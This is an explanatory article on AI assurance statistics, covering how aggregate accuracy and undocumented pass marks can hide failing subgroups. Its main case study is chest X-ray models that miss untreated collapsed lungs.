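# Averages That Hide Failing Groups and Thresholds Without Stated Reasons in AI Assurance

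## How an average and a threshold can mislead

AI assurance is the work of giving justified confidence, based on evidence, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets stated requirements. A hospital needs it before letting software read X-rays, as does a police force before using software to match faces, or a company before releasing a chatbot. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes assurance as a way to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy a system is, and says several kinds of organisation can do it, including the firm that built the system. Software engineers use a stricter definition. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, a vocabulary standard from three standards bodies, assurance consists of claims about a system, an argument for each claim, and evidence supporting each argument.

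Much of the evidence in AI assurance is numerical, and people often make two mistakes with it. The first is accepting a system because of one good average score, although it fails on a particular kind of case. The second is applying a pass mark or cut-off when nobody has written down a reason for it. The arithmetic behind both mistakes is simple, and most of it is older than AI.

### What testers measure

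A tester usually starts with a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Accuracy is the share of those cases the system gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong.

Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as the same mistake, while sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a program that catches 90 of them and correctly raises no alert for 810 of the 900 healthy patients has a sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of 90%. A program that never raises an alert also has an accuracy of 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 patients are healthy, but its sensitivity is zero. When a condition is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how the system performs on people who do not have it.

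Most programs of this kind give each case a score, and someone chooses the operating threshold, the score above which the program acts. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUC is about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two ill patients, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both with no more false alarms. The AUC is the same whichever threshold is used, so a good AUC is no evidence that the threshold is sensible.

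All of these are aggregate metrics when a tester computes them over a whole test set or period of use, because one number then summarises all the cases. A slice is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as a patient group, a language or a road situation. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each slice, and the worst-slice score is the result on the slice where the system does worst.

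### How much an average can conceal

Divide a test set into slices that do not overlap. Let wᵢ be the share of all cases that fall in slice i, and eᵢ the error rate within that slice. The slice contributes wᵢeᵢ to the overall error rate e, so

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

No term in this sum can be negative, so each term is at most e. Dividing by a slice's share w shows that its error rate can be as high as e/w, or 100% if e/w exceeds that. For a system with 98% accuracy, or 2% overall error, the bound is as follows.

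| Slice's share of the test set | Highest possible error rate in the slice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

Suppose a system answers 9,800 of 10,000 test cases correctly. The 200 errors could be spread evenly, so that every slice of the test set has an error rate of about 2% and the average describes each slice fairly. The errors could also all fall in one slice of 200 cases, where the system fails every time. The reported accuracy is 98% in both situations, so a reader can't tell from it which one occurred, however carefully it was computed.

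A slice's share of the test set may differ from its share of real use. Suppose the failing slice makes up 2% of the test cases but 20% of the cases after release, perhaps because a hospital takes in a different population or a product goes on sale in a new country. Accuracy falls from 98% to 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 0% = 80%, even though the software hasn't changed. An overall score depends on both the system and the mix of cases, so it holds for another mix only if the system performs equally well on every slice.

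The same is true of sensitivity and AUC, except that a group's weight depends on its share of the true cases. If 2% of patients with a disease have an unusual form of it, a program can miss all of those patients and still reach a sensitivity of 98%.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on which developers compare language models. They tested 36 models from five families and, for each model, grouped the questions by how similarly the model behaved on them. Their index, called Harmony, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when performance is even across the groups. They then removed overly similar questions, most aggressively where Harmony was low, to see whether the overall scores would change. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA,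 which covers medical research, often by a statistically significant amount. The experiment shows that some headline scores depend heavily on the mix of questions, but not which mix is right.

Harmony is also a summary number, so it too can hide a failing group. If the 9,800 correct answers in the example above are split evenly into nine groups and the 200 failures form a tenth, the published formula gives an index of about 0.95. The index would be about 0.98 if the small group had done as well as the rest, so a total failure on 2% of the cases lowers it by about 0.03.

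A model's rank, like its score, can vary by subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared models on English questions sorted by category and found that the median model's rank differed by five places between its best and worst subjects. Models with overall scores within five percentage points of each other could have quite different strengths. A buyer who chooses the model with the highest overall rank may well get the wrong one for the job.

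### When every slice improves and the average falls

An average can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose that a developer tests an old version of a system mostly on easy cases, and a new version on a harder mix:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 855 of 900 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) |
| New version | 485 of 500 (97%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 785 of 1,000 (78.5%) |

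The new version is better on both easy and hard cases, but its overall score is 12 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician who discussed such tables in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces his example, in which 40 of 52 patients receive a treatment. Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. Yet treated patients do better among both men (8 of 13 recover, against 4 of 7 untreated) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). The overall rates hide this because the treated patients were mostly women and the untreated mostly men, and men recover more often than women with or without treatment.

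A more recent example comes from early Covid-19 data. The share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but lower in Italy within every age group.

The reversal can happen only when the two versions of a system face different mixes of cases. If the mix is the same, a version that is better on every slice is also better on average, so running both on one shared test set removes the problem. The reversal can still occur when someone compares two hospitals, two years of operation, or two suppliers who each report results from their own customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most 3% of randomly generated tables showed full reversals. That is somewhat reassuring, but real comparisons are not random tables, and a developer who sends the difficult cases to the newest model produces the pattern above.

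Researchers also use the name "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training language models against one kind of bias damaged fairness on other attributes. The pooled analysis found no damage, but splitting the results by context showed significant degradation in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but the stricter definition requires every subgroup to show the same trend, opposite to the trend in the total. A harm that appears in one kind of context and is hidden by pooling looks more like the ordinary dilution of a weighted average, though the pooled result is misleading under either name.

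### Why checking slices is hard

The obvious remedy is to report every slice. It runs into two statistical obstacles, and they pull against each other.

A slice has fewer cases than the whole, so there is less evidence about it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no serious complications. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest risk consistent with seeing no events is the p for which this chance equals 5%. For n above about 30, this p is close to 3/n. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which nobody had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as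 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also holds for a subgroup, with the subgroup's own size as n. A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure has a true error rate of at most about 0.03%, but for a slice with 200 of those tests the limit is 1.5%. Lowering that slice's limit to 1% takes 300 clean results within it. If the slice is 2% of ordinary traffic, random sampling will need about 15,000 tests to include that many, while collecting the rare cases on purpose takes far fewer. The tests must also be independent, so 300 photographs of the same street corner count as much closer to one test than to 300.

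The other obstacle is that a tester who examines many slices will find some that look bad by chance. The usual convention is to flag a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the 0.05 level. Bland (2004) shows in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* that with 20 independent tests and nothing wrong anywhere, the chance of no false alarm is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore 64%.

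Bland's best illustration is a simulated trial in which researchers randomly divided the records of 1,073 heart patients into two groups and analysed them as if the groups had received different treatments. Survival was the same overall, but among patients with three diseased arteries and an abnormal heartbeat contraction, it differed significantly between the two groups. It would have been easy to invent a medical explanation for the difference.

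The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 level by the number of tests, so with 20 slices each is tested at the 0.0025 level. This makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose that a system's normal error rate is 2% and each slice contains 200 test cases. At the 0.05 level, a tester flags a slice with eight or more errors; after the correction, the tester flags only slices with twelve or more. A slice with a true error rate of 4%, twice the normal rate, will have at least eight errors about 55% of the time but at least twelve only 11% of the time. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* makes the same objection in general terms, that corrected tests miss differences that matter, and favors having researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why.

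Medicine has reporting rules for much of this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, advises against running many subgroup analyses and recommends stating which ones were examined, why, and how many were planned in advance. Assurance can adopt the advice on disclosure more readily than the advice to limit analyses. A drug trial that reports a chance benefit in one subgroup may put patients on a useless drug, whereas a false alarm about a slice of a test set only leads to another batch of tests. Where new data are easy to collect, it is reasonable to check many slices with a lenient threshold and then retest the flagged ones on fresh cases. Where data are scarce, as with rare diseases or serious crashes, this retesting is not possible, and the honest finding for many slices is that their performance is unknown.

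Neither obstacle arises for a slice that nobody has thought to label. This situation is called hidden stratification, where performance differs across subsets of the data that have no labels to identify them.

### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" covers three different things in assurance, and arguments about one often drift into another.

An operating threshold is the score above which a running system acts, for example by returning a face match or raising a hospital alert. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common true cases are.

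A pass mark is the measured result that a system must reach for someone to accept it, such as 98% accuracy or 90% sensitivity. It is set outside the system, in a contract, a standard or a release policy. A pass mark can interfere with the choice of operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. If a contract requires 90% sensitivity but doesn't mention specificity, a supplier can quickly meet the requirement by lowering the operating threshold, which will give the hospital's staff more false alarms to deal with.

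Some AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example at helping with a cyberattack, at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Reaching a capability threshold brings duties, while reaching a pass mark brings permission, so a developer has an incentive to score below the first and above the second. To allow for uncertainty, a cautious buyer checks whether the low end of the plausible range is above the pass mark, and a cautious developer checks whether the high end is below the capability threshold.

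### What a documented rationale contains

A documented rationale is a five-part written account of why a threshold has its value, detailed enough for others to check. An example of a threshold is a clinic's rule that it will buy a screening program only if the program's sensitivity is at least 90%.

- The harm that the number stands for. At 90%, one ill patient in ten goes home with a false all-clear. The rationale should name what follows, for instance a diagnosis six months late, because 90% is tolerable for some diseases and disgraceful for others.
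- The cost of each kind of error. The clinic might judge one missed patient to be as bad as twenty unnecessary follow-up scans. People can disagree with that ratio, and they can only do so if it is on paper.
- The margin for uncertainty. If the program catches 94 of 100 ill patients in a test, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 87%. Even a perfect 100 of 100 leaves room, by the 3/n rule, for 3% of patients to slip through. The rationale has to say whether 90% applies to the measured figure or to the low end of the range, and how many cases the test must include, overall and in each slice.
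- Who set it and when. A value that a supplier proposed before anyone had seen results is different evidence from a value that the same supplier proposed afterwards.
- What would change it. A new scanner might do, or an older population, or a treatment that makes late diagnosis less dangerous.

If a document does not state what its 90% threshold is meant to ensure, a reviewer can confirm that a system scored 91% but cannot check whether 90% was enough.

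If nobody recorded what a pass mark was meant to control, nobody can adapt it to a new population either. The 98% system above might have passed because its failing slice was 2% of cases, and a buyer who expects that slice to be 20% needs to know whether the pass mark took the mix of cases into account. By contrast, the 0.05 significance level is a convention, but it has a known purpose, which is to control the rate of false alarms in a single test. Statisticians could therefore work out that it must fall to 0.0025 for twenty tests.

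The third difficulty is that when a threshold has no stated reason, people have no basis for judging a proposal to change it. If a manager proposes lowering it by two points to meet a deadline or quieten complaints, nobody can show that the change conflicts with the reason for the original figure. The same is true if a critic wants to raise it.

Even an arbitrary threshold has some value, since it avoids a new negotiation over each system and makes results comparable. But "we chose a round number so that all suppliers would face the same test" is itself a reason that can be stated, and a reader who sees it knows not to treat the number as a boundary between safe and unsafe.

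### What changes when people aim at the number

In the examples so far, nobody has tried to influence the score, but people usually do. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens then. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the measure of money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in a reference entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the entry, he acknowledges that this was a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

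The familiar version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audits of British universities. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart.

Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its model, which resembles a pass mark, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts anything whose M is at or above a threshold c.

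In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing high values of the proxy also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 97%, and tests each on its own sample of 1,000 cases. The chance that at least one scores 98% or better is roughly even. If the team submits that version, a system with a true accuracy of 97% meets a 98% pass mark without any cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this variant is unavoidable for any inexact measure. Larger tests reduce the effect, however, and a fresh test of the chosen version will expose it.

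The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure, so readings near its limit don't predict damage the way readings in ordinary weather do. A simple formula fitted to ordinary cases can go wrong in the same way at the extremes.

Causal failure occurs when an action changes the proxy but not the goal. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills will raise marks on two exams, but marks on one then become a weaker guide to performance on the other. In the extreme case, someone alters the marks themselves. In assurance, a developer who trains a model on questions that closely resemble the test does something similar, perhaps with good intentions.

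In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals may exploit a measure they know the regulator will use, or the regulator may create the problem by offering a reward. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as possibly legend.

These mechanisms are often conflated with the concealment described earlier. An average conceals a failing slice even when nobody is trying to raise the average, because it is a weighted sum. This would be true even of a score computed in secret by a tester with no stake in the result. Trying to raise the average adds further harm, because it steers effort toward whatever increases the score.

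If a team lowers the error rate of slice i by d, the formula shows that the overall error falls by wᵢd. An improvement of one percentage point on a slice with half of all cases therefore lowers the overall error fifty times as much as the same improvement on a slice with 1% of cases. A team with a deadline will work on the common cases first, which is the right choice by the measure it has. Most developers also train their models to reduce average error, so training favors the common cases before any manager has set a target.

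A pass mark also distorts where developers put their effort. Raising a system's score from 97.9% to 98.0% turns a failure into a pass, while a further rise to 99% does not change the result. Developers therefore focus on results just below the mark and stop once they pass it. The easiest way to pass may be to adjust the operating threshold slightly or retake the test, but neither fixes the 200 cases that fail every time.

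Using the worst-slice score as the target instead of the average would correct the first of these distortions, so it deserves serious consideration. But it also gives developers a new number to aim for. With twenty slices of 200 tests each and a true error rate of 2% in all of them, the worst slice will show an error rate of 4% or more about 64% of the time by chance alone, so a developer may spend months trying to fix a difference that isn't real. Whoever draws the slices can also influence the score. For example, merging the 200 failing cases with 1,800 that the system gets right lowers the worst-slice error rate from 100% to 10%.

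## Chest X-ray software that misses untreated collapsed lungs

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Without treatment it can kill a patient within hours. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Hospitals X-ray these patients again to check the lung, and the new image often gets the same label as the first. A large collection of X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore includes many patients whose doctors had already found the collapse.

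Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They tested a public copy of CheXNet, a neural network whose developers had reported radiologist-level results, on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. The team labelled the test cases by whether the patient had a drain and scored the two groups separately.

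| Collapsed-lung cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

In this test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so most of the positive cases behind the 0.87 score were patients already being treated. The program did worst on untreated patients, for whom an alert could save a life. A drain is easy to see on an X-ray and usually accompanies the label "pneumothorax", so a network can score well by detecting drains. The drain is what researchers call a shortcut or spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but isn't part of the disease.

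The gap between the two groups is well supported. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a close reproduction that used drain labels from a separately trained program. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites another team's finding that sensitivity dropped by 13.2% on data without drains.

The 80% drain share is less certain. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used drain labels for 3,543 collapsed lungs from the same collection and found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. They note that this disagrees with the 80% figure and advise caution because non-experts made many of the labels. The AUCs weakly suggest a value in between. If all three were calculated with the same set of X-rays without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC is an average of the other two, weighted by drain share. A share of 80% would then give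 0.91, while 0.87 needs a share of about 59%. This is only tentative evidence, because the team that reported the AUCs may have used different negative cases for each group. Even at a share of 45%, the overall AUC would be about 0.85, well above the 0.77 for untreated patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a smaller gap in a program for spotting broken hips, which had an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. It missed about twelve fractures in total, about four of them subtle. It missed none of the 192 moderately displaced fractures, which a doctor is also unlikely to overlook. With 38 cases, the true sensitivity for subtle fractures could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. The overall sensitivity would have been the same even if all twelve missed fractures had been subtle.

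### Three ways to find an unlabelled slice

The term "hidden stratification" comes from this paper, which associates weak performance on a slice of the data with four conditions: the slice is rare, its labels are unreliable, its visual signs are subtle, or a shortcut that works elsewhere in the data fails there. The paper tests three ways of finding these slices, and each misses something different.

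The most thorough method is schema completion, in which experts list the relevant subtypes in advance and label them in the test set. The paper applies it to the hip fractures and to MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A network trained on those two labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall. The AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, though these were only 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Poor labels probably contributed to the low figure, because the original annotators had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The paper describes this gap as unlikely to harm anyone, since the condition is rarely urgent. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and covers only the subtypes the experts thought of. The list can also become out of date when a new treatment leaves a new mark on X-rays.

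In error auditing, a person looks through the program's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, and labels only the slices that look suspicious. This takes less work and can reveal failures nobody expected. But it depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and a rare slice may produce too few errors for anyone to see one, even if the program fails on it every time.

The third method leaves the first search to an algorithm. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and images it processes similarly have similar lists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the images of each condition into two to five clusters. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person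 comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. For MURA, the clusters were nearly useless, with hardware in 29% of the images in one and 26% in the other.

This third approach has grown into a field called slice discovery. Olesen and colleagues used a more elaborate version to find the drain shortcut again, along with what looks like a new one in detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Among X-rays of people without atelectasis, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the sampled images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among X-rays of people with the condition, cables appeared in 50% of the sampled images from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. A network that treats cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern.

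A person still has to describe what the images in a cluster have in common, and people often disagree. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), three people described each of 40 slices produced by two discovery algorithms. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. The features used for clustering can also be a problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training tends to make a network insensitive to variations irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. Clusters built from the network's own features may therefore not separate errors caused by those differences.

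### Why training for a good average leaves weak slices

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters θ to make its average loss small, where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. For n training examples, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. Every example has equal weight, so a pattern that holds for nearly all of them is worth learning even if it fails completely for the rest.

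The standard demonstration is in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures broke the pattern, so a rule that used only the background would be right 95% of the time. A large network can combine that rule with memorised answers for the 240 exceptions and get every training picture right, but the memorised answers don't help with new pictures. The trained network's test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

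Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average over all examples with the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest. Training minimises

max over groups g of [average ℓ in group g]

which requires a group label for every training example. At first this barely helped on two of their three tasks, because a network that fits every training picture perfectly has no error left to reduce in any group. Group DRO worked once the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. The table compares ordinary training with the combined method on the birds, on guessing hair colour from photographs, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

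| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The method raised accuracy in the worst group by 12 to 46 points and lowered average accuracy by about one point, which looked like a very good result. Later researchers have found the method less distinctive and less reliable than the figures in the table suggest.

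Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded examples until all groups were the same size and then trained in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for ordinary training. The method ran about seven times faster than group DRO. Group labels mattered most for choosing among finished models. When the researchers chose by average accuracy, without using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the training method. A team that can label only a few hundred images should therefore probably label the ones it uses to choose its model.

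*Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets and found that they improved robustness only for shortcuts and class imbalance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) describes a medical imaging case in which group DRO gave extra weight to the wrong groups until the researchers added a correction.

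The choice of groups can also determine whether the remedy helps. Several studies had found that chest X-ray networks performed differently on men and women, and balancing the sexes in the training data had not removed the gap. Olesen and colleagues traced most of the gap for collapsed lungs to chest drains. When they made drains equally common in men and women in the test set, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant.

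In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally. They selected X-rays so that a pacemaker usually accompanied fluid around the lungs, more consistently in one sex than the other, and built three other data sets with the same structure. Each had a shortcut (here the pacemaker) and a second attribute (here sex) that divided the cases into a better-served and a worse-served group. Ordinary training gave 70.5% accuracy on the worse-served group, averaged over the four data sets. Training on groups defined by the second attribute lowered this to 69.4%, while training on groups defined by the shortcut and the diagnosis raised it to 77.9%. Giving women's X-rays more weight leaves the link between pacemakers and disease intact within each sex, so the network keeps using it. The researchers advise leaving the training unchanged if nobody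 knows what causes a gap. However, the experiment covers only shortcuts, and a group that does badly because it has too few examples may well need more weight.

### How much of a discovered gap is built in

Most hospitals and developers have no labels for drains or pacemakers, and few approved medical devices come with results broken down by patient group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested whether slice discovery could find failing groups without such labels. As of October 2026, this was one of the largest trials of slice discovery on real medical images. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a collection with unusually full patient records, and trained a network to detect an enlarged heart. A clustering algorithm then divided the images into 15 slices based on the network's predictions and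 on features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. They fitted the clusters on one part of the data and measured performance on a separate test set of 22,281 images. For comparison, they also divided the test set by attributes in the records, such as sex, age, race, body mass index and the angle of the X-ray.

| | 15 discovered slices | 17 slices from patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61–92% | 80–94% |
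| Sensitivity | 10–98% | 39–60% |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

The authors conclude that slice discovery exposes performance gaps that patient records miss. They strengthened their design by using separate data for fitting and testing, which guards against clusters that only fit noise, and by correcting their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Using CLIP's features also partly answers the objection about networks that ignore how an image was taken.

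However, using the predictions to help group patients causes a problem. Suppose someone divides the patients into those the network flags and those it does not. Sensitivity is 100% and specificity is zero among the flagged patients, and the figures are reversed among the rest. This happens with any program, good or bad, even when there is no hidden group of patients.

The overall results show how large the effect could be. The network had a sensitivity of 47%, a specificity of 94% and an accuracy of 87%, which imply that about 15% of the patients had an enlarged heart. Of every 1,000 patients, it would flag about 70 of the 150 with the condition and 51 of the 850 without it. It would therefore be right about 58% of the patients it flagged and 91% of the others. Splitting patients only by whether the network flagged them produces about the same spread in accuracy as the 15 discovered slices.

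The worst discovered slice looks a lot like the flagged half of that split. Its description in the paper is "positive preds", its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 2%. Its accuracy is 61%, the same as the highest share of enlarged hearts in any slice. This is expected, because when a network flags almost everyone, its accuracy is close to the share of patients who have the condition. It was also the only slice whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining patients. The way the slice was formed may partly explain that difference, because patients with similar scores are harder to rank. A hospital would learn from this slice that about four in ten alarms are false, which it could have calculated without clustering.

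Some of the other gaps are harder to explain away. In a slice with many men of high body mass index, the network detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, plus or minus ten points. In a test on X-rays with artificial marks added to create known subgroups, the method separated every combination of marks, so it can evidently find real groups when the visual differences are strong. To learn how much of the main result is real, the researchers could repeat the clustering with the weight on the predictions set to zero. They could also report the spread from clusters built on predictions alone, as a baseline.

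They tried one practical use, retraining the network with group DRO and treating the second-worst slice as a group because many of its images showed pacemakers. On 200 test images with pacemaker labels, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is encouraging, but a few images could account for it.

### Systems with and without the gap

X-ray software need not fail on untreated collapsed lungs. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial program on 2,557 chest X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. Three specialist chest radiologists established the correct answers. The program's AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind in which pressure builds up in the chest. The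 researchers also scored the program on subgroups defined by whether the patient had a drain, had fractures, had air under the skin or was upright. Its performance in every subgroup was statistically non-inferior to its overall result, with a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 counted as clinically significant.

A margin of 0.05 would have revealed the problem in the 2019 study, where the AUC for patients without a drain was 0.10 below the overall AUC. This is good evidence that careful development can remove the gap between patients with and without drains or at least make it small. But the evidence covers only subgroups that the researchers named in advance, and a good AUC in each does not guarantee good sensitivity in each. If patients with drains tend to get higher scores, software that uses a single operating threshold can still detect collapsed lungs more often in them than in untreated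 patients.

The check is still necessary with more recent technology. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five small open models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, on seven conditions. For each condition, they used 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that did not. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs. They also missed all 432 from a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each collapse, including the 144 largest. Rewording the question or changing the image resolution made almost no difference, and a version of Qwen about ten times larger found only 19 of the original 432. The wrong answers came with fluent explanations, for example that the lungs looked fully inflated, so a doctor reading one would have no hint of a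 problem.

The two models had overall accuracies of 51.8% and 53.4% on questions where guessing gives 50%, so their averages alone were reason enough to reject them. The averages were more misleading for the better models. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, against 62.0% for Lingshu, but it detected only 38% of the collapsed lungs in the first collection, while Lingshu detected 67%. Lingshu also did better on the second collection, even after allowing for its higher rate of false alarms. An emergency department that chose by overall accuracy would have picked the worse model for detecting collapsed lungs.

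### When equal scores mislead

It is tempting to treat a difference between slices as a fault and equal scores as a sign that all is well. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a paper led by researchers at Google, argue that neither conclusion is safe without assumptions about what caused the data to look as they do. Suppose that a program's sensitivity for collapsed lungs depends on how large the collapse is, and that men and women arrive at the hospital with different mixes:

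| | Large collapses | Small collapses | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% of cases, 95% caught | 60% of cases, 70% caught | 80% |
| Women | 80% of cases, 85% caught | 20% of cases, 60% caught | 80% |

The program's overall scores for men and women are equal, yet it is ten points worse for women at either size. It is just as easy to construct the reverse case, where a program performs identically for men and women at each size but has different overall scores for them.

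Pfohl and colleagues prove a more general version. They show that even the best possible predictor, trained on unlimited and representative data, can perform differently across groups, depending on how the groups differ. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a predictor that ignores group membership has equal sensitivity and specificity in each. If the disease also looks different, sensitivity and specificity are generally not equal. In every case they analyse, the best possible predictor can still score differently across groups on at least one measure.

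They propose adding a controlled comparison, which reweights the whole population to match the group's mix on a chosen variable. In the example, reweighting the men's results to match the women's mix of sizes gives a sensitivity of 90% and reveals the ten-point gap. But the choice of variable depends on a belief about causes.

When Olesen and colleagues balanced men and women by whether they had a chest drain, the gap between the sexes mostly disappeared. This is good evidence about what caused the gap but very poor evidence that the program is safe, because untreated patients of both sexes would still be at risk. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method. A controlled comparison does not always distinguish a gap caused by the data from one caused by a badly fitted model, and even a very poor model can pass.

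Biased data are even harder to deal with. The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from radiologists' written reports, so a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed is labeled healthy. If a program also misses it, its answer is marked correct, and dividing the test set into slices will not reveal the mistake.

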